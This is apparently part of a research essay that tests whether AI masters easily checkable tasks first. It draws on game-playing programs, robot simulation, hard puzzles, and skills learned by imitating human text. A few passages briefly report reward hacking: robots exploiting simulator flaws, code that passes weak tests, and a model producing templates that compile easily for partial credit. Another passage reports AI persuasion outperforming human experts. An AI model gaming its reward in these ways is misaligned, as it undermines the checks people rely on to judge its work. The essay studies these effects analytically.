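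Data on everyday work at AI companies come closer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal horizons at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

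These gaps are far larger than Greenblatt's two or three times, but the comparisons differ. Greenblatt estimated horizons at 50% success, while Naam used 80% and converted ECI scores into horizons instead of measuring them directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% are, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Much of the work was also software, which may be easy to check but poorly specified. Slow progress on it is therefore evidence that messy work is hard for AI, whether or not checking is the main reason.

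A test at Epoch AI comes closer to the design a comparison needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. But the test covers models from a single period, so it can't show whether progress sped up.

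To turn such a test into a series, researchers would have to give the same tasks to models from before 2024 and to new ones. The tasks would have to range from very easy to very hard, so that weak models score above zero and strong ones score below the maximum. Graders would need to judge old and new work together, without knowing which model produced it, because their standards may rise as they get used to better output. At least two people should grade each piece, to show how much graders disagree. Researchers would also need a matching set of checkable tasks with similar length, context and human data, and a scale that made gains on the two sets comparable.

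The set would have to be large. With 50 tasks and models that pass about half, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 10 percentage points, as big as many of the improvements a researcher would want to detect. With 1,000 tasks, it falls to about 2 points. But if two experts each spent an hour on every result from 12 models, the grading would take 24,000 hours in total, or about 12 person-years of full-time work.

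## Games, simulators and robots before language models

Language models provide only a few years of evidence, and nearly all of them learned from human text before they practised any task. Game-playing programs go back much further, and some learned without human examples. They are therefore a cleaner test of what easy checking can do by itself.

### Why board games suit practice

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) explains why researchers had favoured board games for decades. Playing well is difficult, but the measure of success is clear, and a computer can easily simulate the board, apply the rules and determine who won. Resetting the game also takes almost no time.

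Games with two opposing sides also allow self-play, in which a program plays against itself. A beginner that played only against a champion would lose every game and get no useful signal, like a model whose eight attempts at a problem all fail. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half of the games that aren't drawn, at any skill level. If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the players are equal and is about 0.01 for a player who wins one game in 100.

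But a program can beat a copy of itself and still play badly. It may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works there, a problem that Tesauro says researchers had already met in checkers and Go. It may also cycle through the same strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player would by always countering the last move. Developers later reduced this risk by making programs play against their older versions too.

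The table compares six programs that learned partly or wholly by playing:

| Program | Reward | Practice | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (backgammon, early 1990s) | Result of the game, with more for a double win | 200,000 games without expert features, and more for the strongest version | Lost to a former world champion by one point over 40 games |
| AlphaGo (Go, 2015–16) | Win or loss | About 1.3 million games to improve its moves and 30 million to learn to judge positions | Beat the European champion 5–0; a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players |
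| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017) | Win or loss | 4.9 million games in three days | Beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Win, draw or loss | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go | Beat a leading program in each game |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2, 2019) | Win or loss, plus points for gold, destroyed buildings and other progress | About 45,000 years of play | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
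| AlphaStar (StarCraft II, 2019) | Mainly win or loss | Up to 200 years of play per agent in an early version | Ranked above 99.8% of human players |

### From backgammon to Go

TD-Gammon was a neural network that looked at a backgammon position and predicted the result. To choose a move, it scored the position after every legal move and picked the best. Training shifted each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual result. In simplified form:

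change in parameters = learning rate × (next prediction − current prediction) × gradient of the current prediction

The gradient measures how each parameter affects the prediction. The full method also corrects earlier predictions, with the correction multiplied by a factor λ for each move back. If λ is 0.7, the prediction from three moves earlier gets 0.7³, or about a third, of the correction. A single result at the end of the game can therefore correct the network's predictions for every move.

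TD-Gammon began by playing at random, so badly that some games lasted thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics. After 200,000 games, given only the positions of the pieces, it was about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. He then gave it the features that people had designed for Neurogammon, and it became far better than any previous program. Since both programs now had the same expert features, the comparison suggests that learning from play worked better than learning from expert games. For three of the opening rolls, TD-Gammon's analysis also showed that another move was better than the one experts had favoured for 30 years, and experts switched to it.

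Go is as easy to score as backgammon, so verifier's law doesn't explain why programs took about two more decades to master it. Tesauro foresaw some of the difficulty. Dice expose a program to varied positions and help ensure that the game ends. Without them, two players moving at random may repeat the same moves forever and never reach a reward. He also expected the simple early strategies that gave TD-Gammon a good start to work less well in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

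*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn this judgment from human games or from self-play. AlphaGo used both. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind first trained a network to imitate moves from 160,000 games by strong human players, then used self-play to produce a second network that beat the first in more than 80% of games.

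When trained on human games, AlphaGo's network for judging who was winning memorized the results, and its error was about twice as large on new games (0.37) as on the games it had seen (0.19). The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which made the two errors almost equal. Human games were still useful for suggesting moves. AlphaGo's search worked better with suggestions from a network trained to imitate people than from the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

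AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. At each turn it used its network to search ahead, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then taught the network to favor the moves the search chose and to predict the winner more accurately. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate expert moves. The imitator predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This is strong evidence that practice can replace human data when the rules are exact and a program can play many games quickly.

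AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played its 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate them. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Endless games were easy to prevent by declaring a draw after a maximum number of moves. In a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

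AlphaZero's only domain knowledge was the rules, but with them it could work out exactly which position would follow any series of moves, and so try out plans without playing them. A salesperson can't predict with that certainty how a customer will respond to each possible offer.

### Video games with less complete information

Dota 2 is harder to learn from wins and losses alone. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only part of the map. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions per hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI's team therefore added points for things players generally agree are good, such as collecting gold. They drew up the list at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game,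 and hardly changed it.

In a small experiment, the researchers removed these points and rewarded only the final result. The program learned much more slowly but still came to beat a simple hand-written opponent consistently. It reached 155 on the team's rating scale, compared with 100 for that opponent and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. The program could therefore learn a good deal from clear final results alone, though the experiment doesn't show that it could have reached the top level that way.

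OpenAI Five used records of human games only to vary which items its heroes bought during training. People still supplied a lot of knowledge by choosing the rewards and writing fixed rules for buying items and developing abilities. They also simplified the game by allowing only 17 of its 117 heroes, so the victory over the champions shows mastery of a large part of Dota 2 but not all of it. When OpenAI (2019) tried training with up to 25 heroes, the program reached about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks, but did not reach professional level in time for the match.

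Within those limits, the program won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against the public, or 99% excluding the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned.

The training computers ran each game at about half its normal speed, because this let them run more than twice as many games at once. Running many copies made this much practice feasible, and physical equipment is much harder to copy.

AlphaStar relied more on human examples. According to DeepMind (2019), it began by imitating human games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and armies. Imitation alone produced an agent that won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, roughly the level of a human player in the gold league, well below the top. Agents then practised against one another, and some learned to exploit others' weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*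 reports that the final system reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races.

The two projects brought in human knowledge in different ways. OpenAI wrote much of it into the rewards and fixed rules, while DeepMind took it from recorded games. Both approaches helped the programs get past the stage where nearly every strategy fails. The video games Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack show how important that help is, because AI was slow to master them even though they are also easy to simulate and score.

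### From simulation to hardware

As early as 1995, Tesauro asked whether his method would work for controlling robots. He warned that the method might lose the important advantage of simulating the whole environment, and suggested starting with tasks such as path planning, where a simulation can capture most of what matters.

A physics simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it will move over a tiny fraction of a second, then repeats the calculation. Thousands of copies can run at once, so a simulated robot can gain years of experience in a day. Falls don't damage any hardware, and scoring is easy because the simulator already stores the position of every object.

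A robot trained in a simulator also learns from the simulator's mistakes. If simulated feet grip the floor too well, the robot may learn a way of walking that makes it slip on a real floor. Its score can accurately measure how it performed in the simulation without predicting how it would perform in a kitchen. A similar problem arises when a model is trained to write code against tests that let incorrect programs pass.

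Developers therefore randomize the simulation by changing the friction, the weight of objects, the strength of the motors, the delay before a command takes effect, and often the colours and lighting. The robot has to learn behaviour that works across these versions, and developers hope the real world will be similar enough to one of them. OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to turn a block. It trained the controller entirely in simulation, with the same system it used for Dota 2, then ran it on a physical hand. Researchers have also used randomized simulations to teach four-legged robots to walk over rough ground.

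Training with randomized friction can teach a robot to grip too hard. Suppose two fingers hold a paper cup weighing 4 newtons, about 400 grams. The friction they provide is at most 2 × μ × F, where F is the force from each finger and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 4 newtons. A robot that has learned to use exactly that force will drop the cup if the real μ is 0.25. If it trains with values of μ from 0.2 to 0.8, it can learn to always press with 10 newtons, which is enough to hold the cup at any of those values but may crush it. A better solution is to press harder only when the cup starts to slip, but this requires good sensors and a simulator that represents slipping accurately.

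Contact is hard to simulate because tiny errors can have large effects. A plug that is a millimetre out of place may jam instead of sliding in. Soft objects are harder still, since a shirt can crumple into an enormous number of shapes, and its folds rub against one another. Randomizing the stiffness of the cloth doesn't help if the simulator can't reproduce how real cloth bunches up. Simulation works better for walking because the robot's body is mostly rigid, only its feet usually touch anything, and the robot can often correct a small error with its next step.

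### Why handling objects lagged

In the earlier example of folding a shirt, making the attempts takes more time than judging them. Suppose that folding takes a robot one minute and that shaking the shirt out takes another. A robot that never stops can make 720 attempts a day. It would need about 167 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero played games of chess. A hundred robots would need 20 months, if none broke down and a person or another machine kept resetting the shirts.

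Robots also lack a supply of human examples like the text that language models learn from. Videos show how people's hands move, but not how hard their fingers press or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Developers can collect these examples by having people steer robot arms through a task, but each recording takes a person's time. By 2025, many leading systems for handling objects learned mainly from such demonstrations, often starting from models already trained on images and text. Some developers then let the robots practise the real task and reinforced what worked.

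Recent progress has therefore come from both simulation, which contributed most to walking, and demonstrations, which contributed most to handling objects. Robots had still not mastered handling objects in late 2026, when Erdil forecast that they would fold laundry at roughly human speed the following year.

Robots' lag in handling objects could be due to scarce data as easily as to the difficulty of running many trials. Walking helps separate the two explanations, because developers also had few examples of the right motor commands for four-legged robots, yet practice in simulation was enough to teach them to walk. This success also fits poorly with Moravec's paradox, since walking is at least as old a skill as handling objects. But the comparison is imperfect because walking involves fewer kinds of contact, which makes it easier to simulate and probably easier to learn.

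### Cheap verdicts and cheap attempts

The cost of practice has three parts:

total cost = number of attempts × (cost of an attempt + cost of a reset + cost of a verdict)

In a board game, making an attempt, resetting and judging the result all take very little time. A shirt-folding robot needs two minutes to make an attempt and reset, but judging the result takes only a moment, so a perfect, instant verifier would save almost no time. A language model can write an essay in seconds and start again immediately, but an expert may need an hour to judge it, so a better verifier would save nearly all of the total time.

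Verifier's law may have become popular with language models rather than with robots because a language model's attempts are easy to generate, so the difficulty of checking them is usually what limits practice. Berner and colleagues expected their method to work for any two-team contest that developers could simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, which requires attempts to be easy to generate as well as to score.

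The record of games and robots supports the claim that AI learns quickly by practice when attempts are easy to make and to check, and some of them succeed. It doesn't support ranking tasks by ease of checking alone. The games are also a favourable sample, since researchers chose many of them because they were easy to simulate and score.

Attempts may come to take up a larger share of the time for language models too. If an agent has to work for a day before a test suite can score its program, each copy of the agent makes only one attempt a day, even if the tests take a second.

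## Checkable tasks that AI was slow to master

With some tasks, both the attempts and the checks were quick, and AI still took years to master them. These are the most direct counterexamples to verifier's law. The table counts each delay from the time when researchers first had a convenient automatic check:

| Task | Check available | Mastered | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | 2013 | 2019 | 6 years | Saving promising positions and exploring from them |
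| NetHack, a dungeon game | 2020 | First win by a language model in September 2026 | 6 years | Knowledge from text, plus tools and memory |
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract puzzles | 2019 | By June 2026 | Under 7 years | Models that reason before answering |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 months | Stronger reasoning models with better memory |
| Simple questions about images | Mid-2010s | Not reliably | Over 10 years | – |
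| Factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number | 2001 | No | 25 years so far | – |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Late 1960s | November 2026 | Nearly 60 years | Models good enough at mathematics to find a proof |

### Successes too rare to reinforce

Suppose a model passes a task once in a million attempts. The chance that a group of 64 attempts contains at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^64 ≈ 0.000064

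or about 0.006%. A developer would have to run about 15,600 groups, on average, to find one that taught the model anything. At one pass in 1,000 attempts, 6% of groups contain a success, and at one in 100, 47% do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it, a verifier gives a less noisy reward than human preferences do, but the hard part becomes finding any successes to reward.

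Tasks that need a long series of correct actions can easily have very low pass rates. An agent that picks at random among four actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten in a row right.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a well-known example. To score any points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. DQN, a Google DeepMind program that had learned many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that later programs of the same general kind still scored 2,500 or lower with up to 22 billion frames, nearly 12 years of play.

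Programs did better when researchers gave them a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best of these programs averaged about 11,500 points, more than twice the average human score but far below the human record of 1.2 million. Ecoffet and colleagues thought two problems limited these programs. A program could use up the bonuses in one area, move to another, and lose the ability to return to the edge of the first. The random moves it made to explore could also take it off a long, precise route before it reached anything new.

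The program Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has visited and how it reached each one. It chooses a place from the list, restores the game to that point, makes random moves and adds any new places to the list. To avoid treating every tiny difference as a new place, it shrinks each frame to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and groups the frames that then look the same. Finally, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes under slightly varying conditions, so that it can play without restoring saved positions.

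In the ten-choice example, suppose that every wrong choice returns the agent to a place it has already been. An agent that starts from the beginning after each mistake needs about a million attempts, but one that saves its place whenever it reaches somewhere new needs about four tries per choice, or 40 in total.

Go-Explore averaged about 44,000 points without any knowledge of the game. When the team specified which features mattered, such as the room number and the keys the player held, it averaged over 650,000, and its best run passed 18 million. Go-Explore used the same game scoring that DQN had failed with, but searched differently. Its search also depended on being able to restore any earlier position, a stronger form of Karpathy's requirement that a task be resettable.

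AI has also been slow to master NetHack. A player has to go down more than 50 levels of a dungeon that is different in every game, which often takes tens of thousands of actions, and death is permanent. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a best single run of 25.7%, compared with the previous published best of 20.6%. The percentage estimates how often human players who get that far go on to win.

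GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, on its third attempt. This was the first recorded win by a language-model agent, as far as Kenny (2026) could determine in *An LLM Beat NetHack*. In January, Kenny was building software by hand to help models play, and the models struggled. They could explain the game well but failed to apply that knowledge when playing. Astra wrote its own software for playing and could consult the game's source code. Better memory probably helped too, since Fox and colleagues had found that giving agents a complete, searchable record of past play raised their scores by up to 2.2 times.

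Winning one of three attempts at NetHack falls short of mastery. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins so far, by both AI models and hand-written bots, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky dungeons and easier characters. Their company, Antithesis, which makes software-testing tools, says its search can find a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. This search is more like the first half of Go-Explore than like a player who can survive an unknown dungeon.

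Progress can be quick once wins become common enough to learn from. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models, which could barely beat this card game a few months earlier, win over 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and simple pictures

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a program compares the result with the answer. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Yet in June 2024, almost five years after the puzzles appeared, the AI record was 39%, according to headlines from ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests.

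Every puzzle has its own rule, so patterns remembered from other puzzles are of limited use. The delay ended when models began to reason at length before answering. Language models without this reasoning step were still doing poorly in spring 2026, but the best score had reached 98.5% by June.

AI mastered the later versions of ARC-AGI more quickly. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, and ordinary people could solve every puzzle in it. ARC Prize lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Early scores were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 (*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September.

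Astra's score depended heavily on memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In the second setup, with the most reasoning allowed, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

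AI's trouble with pictures has been more persistent. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Perhaps reasoning can't recover a detail that the model missed in the image.

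The exam makes models look worse than a random set of easy questions would, because a starting question was kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), which chose its 2,876 visual questions for being easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses, so the exam's selection doesn't fully explain the problem.

### Factoring and open mathematics

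RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published in 2001, with a prize for anyone who could find its two prime factors. A computer can check a proposed answer in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the factors, but nobody has found them. Many encryption keys have the same length. According to the Financial Times, the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 don't break those keys.

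If the two factors are about equally long, there are roughly 10^305 primes of the right size, so a random guess has practically no chance of being right. It is also hard to reward a guess for being close. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. The guess 50 × 161 gives 8,050, which is only one short, but neither number is close to a real factor. A model rewarded for nearly correct products would learn to multiply and divide, which isn't the difficult part of factoring.

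Practising on smaller numbers doesn't solve this problem. If a program tries possible factors one by one, adding two digits to the number makes the job take about ten times as long. The best published methods for ordinary computers are quicker but still far too slow for very large numbers. A fast method might exist, and AI might find it.

AI eventually solved open problems in mathematics that people couldn't. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *The Mathematician at the Wall* recounts how Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Their result rests on no unproved assumption, but it doesn't rule out finding a proof of any particular theorem, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled in November 2026.

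The length of AI's delay in mastering a checkable task depends on when the check is counted as usable. Computer-checkable proofs have existed for nearly 60 years, according to the news site ChainCatcher. But before a computer can check a proof in an advanced subject, somebody has to write the subject's definitions in a formal language. The main library of definitions for the formal language Lean dates from 2017. The delay was about nine years counting from then, and for most of that time no model was nearly good enough at mathematics to use the check.

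### Were these tasks impossible, or just late?

Wei's law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If AI's failure so far were enough to show that a task isn't possible to solve, no failure could count against the law. A defender could use that reasoning to exclude factoring RSA-2048, but could also have used it to exclude Montezuma's Revenge in 2015 or the Riemann hypothesis in 2025.

Under the stricter test suggested earlier, a task counts only if people or existing programs already do it with reasonable resources. This excludes RSA-2048 and, before November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis. The Atari game, NetHack, the ARC-AGI puzzles and the questions about images still count because people could do them from the start.

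AI has now solved most of these tasks, so one could also reply that it was merely late. That reply keeps the prediction that AI will eventually solve checkable tasks, but gives up the prediction about which tasks come first. Atari games show the problem because the same software keeps score in all of them. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) concentrated on 11 of 55 games because researchers considered them hard to explore or because the best programs still played them worse than people did. Existing methods could handle the other 44, so something other than ease of checking must have separated the two groups.

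Delays in mastering checkable tasks have become much shorter. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within months. This gives some support to the view that the delays are temporary, but it mostly shows that stronger models need less time, which would also be true if data or access mattered more than ease of checking.

### Would graded rewards have helped?

The best defence of ease of verification as a predictor is that these tasks lacked a useful graded reward, the fifth of Wei's conditions. This can't fully explain the delay, since Wei says that most benchmarks lack such a reward and that AI has solved most benchmarks anyway. The lack of a graded reward matters mainly when a model almost never passes.

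Experiments with language models give this idea some support. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a small model that at first never fully solved any of a family of programming puzzles. The researchers began by rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. Complete solutions remained below 1%, but that was enough to switch to a pass-or-fail reward. After a long period with little improvement, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the puzzles.

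Partial credit doesn't always help a model learn. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model more frequent rewards on a task of finding paths through a network, and it still learned nothing. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set did work, with no change to the training method. But *POPE* (2026) reports that what models learn from easy problems may not help them with hard ones, and can even interfere. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) made as many as 18.9% of hard problems solvable by training on reworked versions of them, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods, but more than 80% remained unsolved.

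A graded reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. In Pitfall, another Atari game, many actions lose a few points and rewards are rare, so programs learned to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start. NetHack has a running score, but *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that the score doesn't always track progress towards winning. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), giving a model partial credit for programs that compiled got training started, but the model also learned to produce templates that compiled easily.

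A more accurate version of the law is therefore that AI learns a checkable task quickly if its current attempts already earn different scores and higher scores lead towards the goal. A developer can test the first condition in advance by sampling a few thousand attempts. This version correctly predicts the failures on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and factoring. But it no longer ranks tasks by ease of checking alone, because its predictions depend on the model as well as the task.

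Even the amended law has trouble explaining why models still get some simple questions about images wrong. A program can draw any number of pictures with a known number of mugs, so nobody has to label them. Models already get most such questions right, which limits what they learn from more practice. If a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group will be correct 78% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. But developers can select the questions it still gets wrong and train on those. Labs may not have put enough effort into this kind of training. If a lab did and the errors persisted, that would be stronger evidence against the law than any of the games.

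## Skills learned early from human examples

AI also learned several hard-to-check skills early, which verifier's law doesn't predict. Before labs began large-scale training against verifiers in 2024, language models could already write fluent prose, summarize articles, translate between major languages and hold a conversation. In one experiment, ordinary readers preferred poems by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to poems by famous poets. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, averaged only 12% on the AIME, a math contest where a program can check every answer.

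### Learning without a judge

Training on a 1,000-token letter of condolence corrects a model's predictions against the text 1,000 times, even if nobody has judged the letter's quality. To predict the next word, the model has to learn grammar, tone and what people tend to say to the bereaved.

Imitation helps less where people have left fewer records. AI has been slower to learn to operate a computer than to write code, and *The next paradigm* attributes this partly to a shortage of good images and video in training data. The paper also stresses how hard it is to run many identical practice attempts.

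After imitation, developers usually train models on people's preferences between answers. This mainly makes a model more likely to do the best of what it can already do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of selection separately. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's political opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. Open models became 2.32 percentage points more persuasive, although the model writing the replies hadn't changed. Training the models to copy earlier successful dialogues added 0.26 points, which wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because AI had done the persuading in those dialogues too.

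Choosing among more replies soon brings little extra benefit. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve and the judge is perfect, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical reply, and the best of 100 only 2.5. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real quality, both gains halve. Selection also helps less when replies vary less, which may be why the leading commercial models gained just 0.63 points from the same method.

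### Conversation that passes for human

In a three-party Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. A machine indistinguishable from a person should win half its games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and paid online participants. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person who used slang, and 36% when it was instructed only to convince the interrogator that it was human. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. In a later set of 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59%.

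The model was the same with both sets of instructions, so the better ones probably brought out a style it had already learned. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that answers to these questions are easy to imitate because the training text contains so many of them. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the other side to ignore its instructions.

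This test measures resemblance to people, which is what imitation trains, so a model could pass it without being especially good company. The result also applies only to written chat with strangers. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues used ten years of private messages to build a system to impersonate one of the team. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish their choices from guessing.

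### Poems, prose and translation

In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed data from Porter and Machery's 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5's poems. They used the answers of 230 participants who didn't know who had written the poems. Each participant rated five human poems and five AI poems, then guessed the author of each. The AI poems averaged 5.30 on a seven-point scale and the human ones 4.18. Only 47.3% of the guesses were right, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

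Newer models have produced similar results in less favourable conditions. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the opening of published Czech poems and asked it for another stanza. The 126 readers guessed correctly 45.8% of the time whether a person or AI had written a stanza, and on average rated the AI stanzas at least as highly as the human ones. Czech makes up less than 1% of typical training text, so a small share seems to be enough, at least for a model that has learned a lot from other languages. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labelled 54% of established poets' poems and 52% of a model's poems as human.

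These experiments show that AI can please or fool most readers, which is a low standard for poetry. Nearly half of the Czech participants said they rarely read it, and people who read little poetry may prefer poems that are easier to follow.

Experts also have trouble recognizing AI's professional prose. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read the abstracts of 15 published studies, each in its original version and three AI-written ones. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters preferred the AI's title to the published one in 61.8% of comparisons. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, readers found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs.

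Translation is a less clear counterexample, because researchers have long been able to score it automatically. The score counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one, so good translations that use different words score lower. It helped researchers compare systems, but the systems learned mainly from the huge number of texts people had already translated.

### Persuasion and sympathy

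Persuasion can be measured, but each attempt requires a new conversation with a person. At 14 minutes per conversation, 5.3 million attempts, the number DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, would take 1.2 million hours.

AI has nevertheless become more persuasive than experts, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly recruited online workers, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, didn't close the gap.

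Much of the advantage came from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The evidence on sympathetic replies is thinner. In the fourth experiment, on charity donations, participants found AI more empathetic than professional canvassers. But they also found it more enjoyable to talk to, more informative and better at arguing, so the empathy score may partly reflect a good overall impression. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, participants still rated human advice about weight loss as slightly more helpful than AI advice, though they mistook half of the AI messages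 for human ones.

### Video

Video generators improved quickly in 2025, even though no program can reliably score how good a clip looks. All Global News' *The Reinforcement Gap* cites OpenAI's Sora 2, which was better than earlier models at keeping objects from vanishing and making them obey the laws of physics. The article suggests that reinforcement learning may have been behind this. If so, developers had probably found ways to check particular qualities, such as whether an object persists between frames. But imitation could also explain much of the progress, because real footage gives a model a detailed target for every frame.

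Video models can generate realistic footage and still fail tasks that are easy to check. According to The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling*, when Sora 2 was asked to delete one object from a scene, it also rearranged others. In a rotation task, it confused the object it had to move with the target region. A program could easily check both tasks. Realism is harder to check, yet video models seem to have learned it first.

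### Does imitation stop at the level of its examples?

Defenders of verifier's law usually explain these cases by arguing that imitation takes a skill to roughly the level of its examples, and that only a verifier can take it further. Results from games support this, since AlphaStar became better than most human players by imitating people but needed practice to reach Grandmaster.

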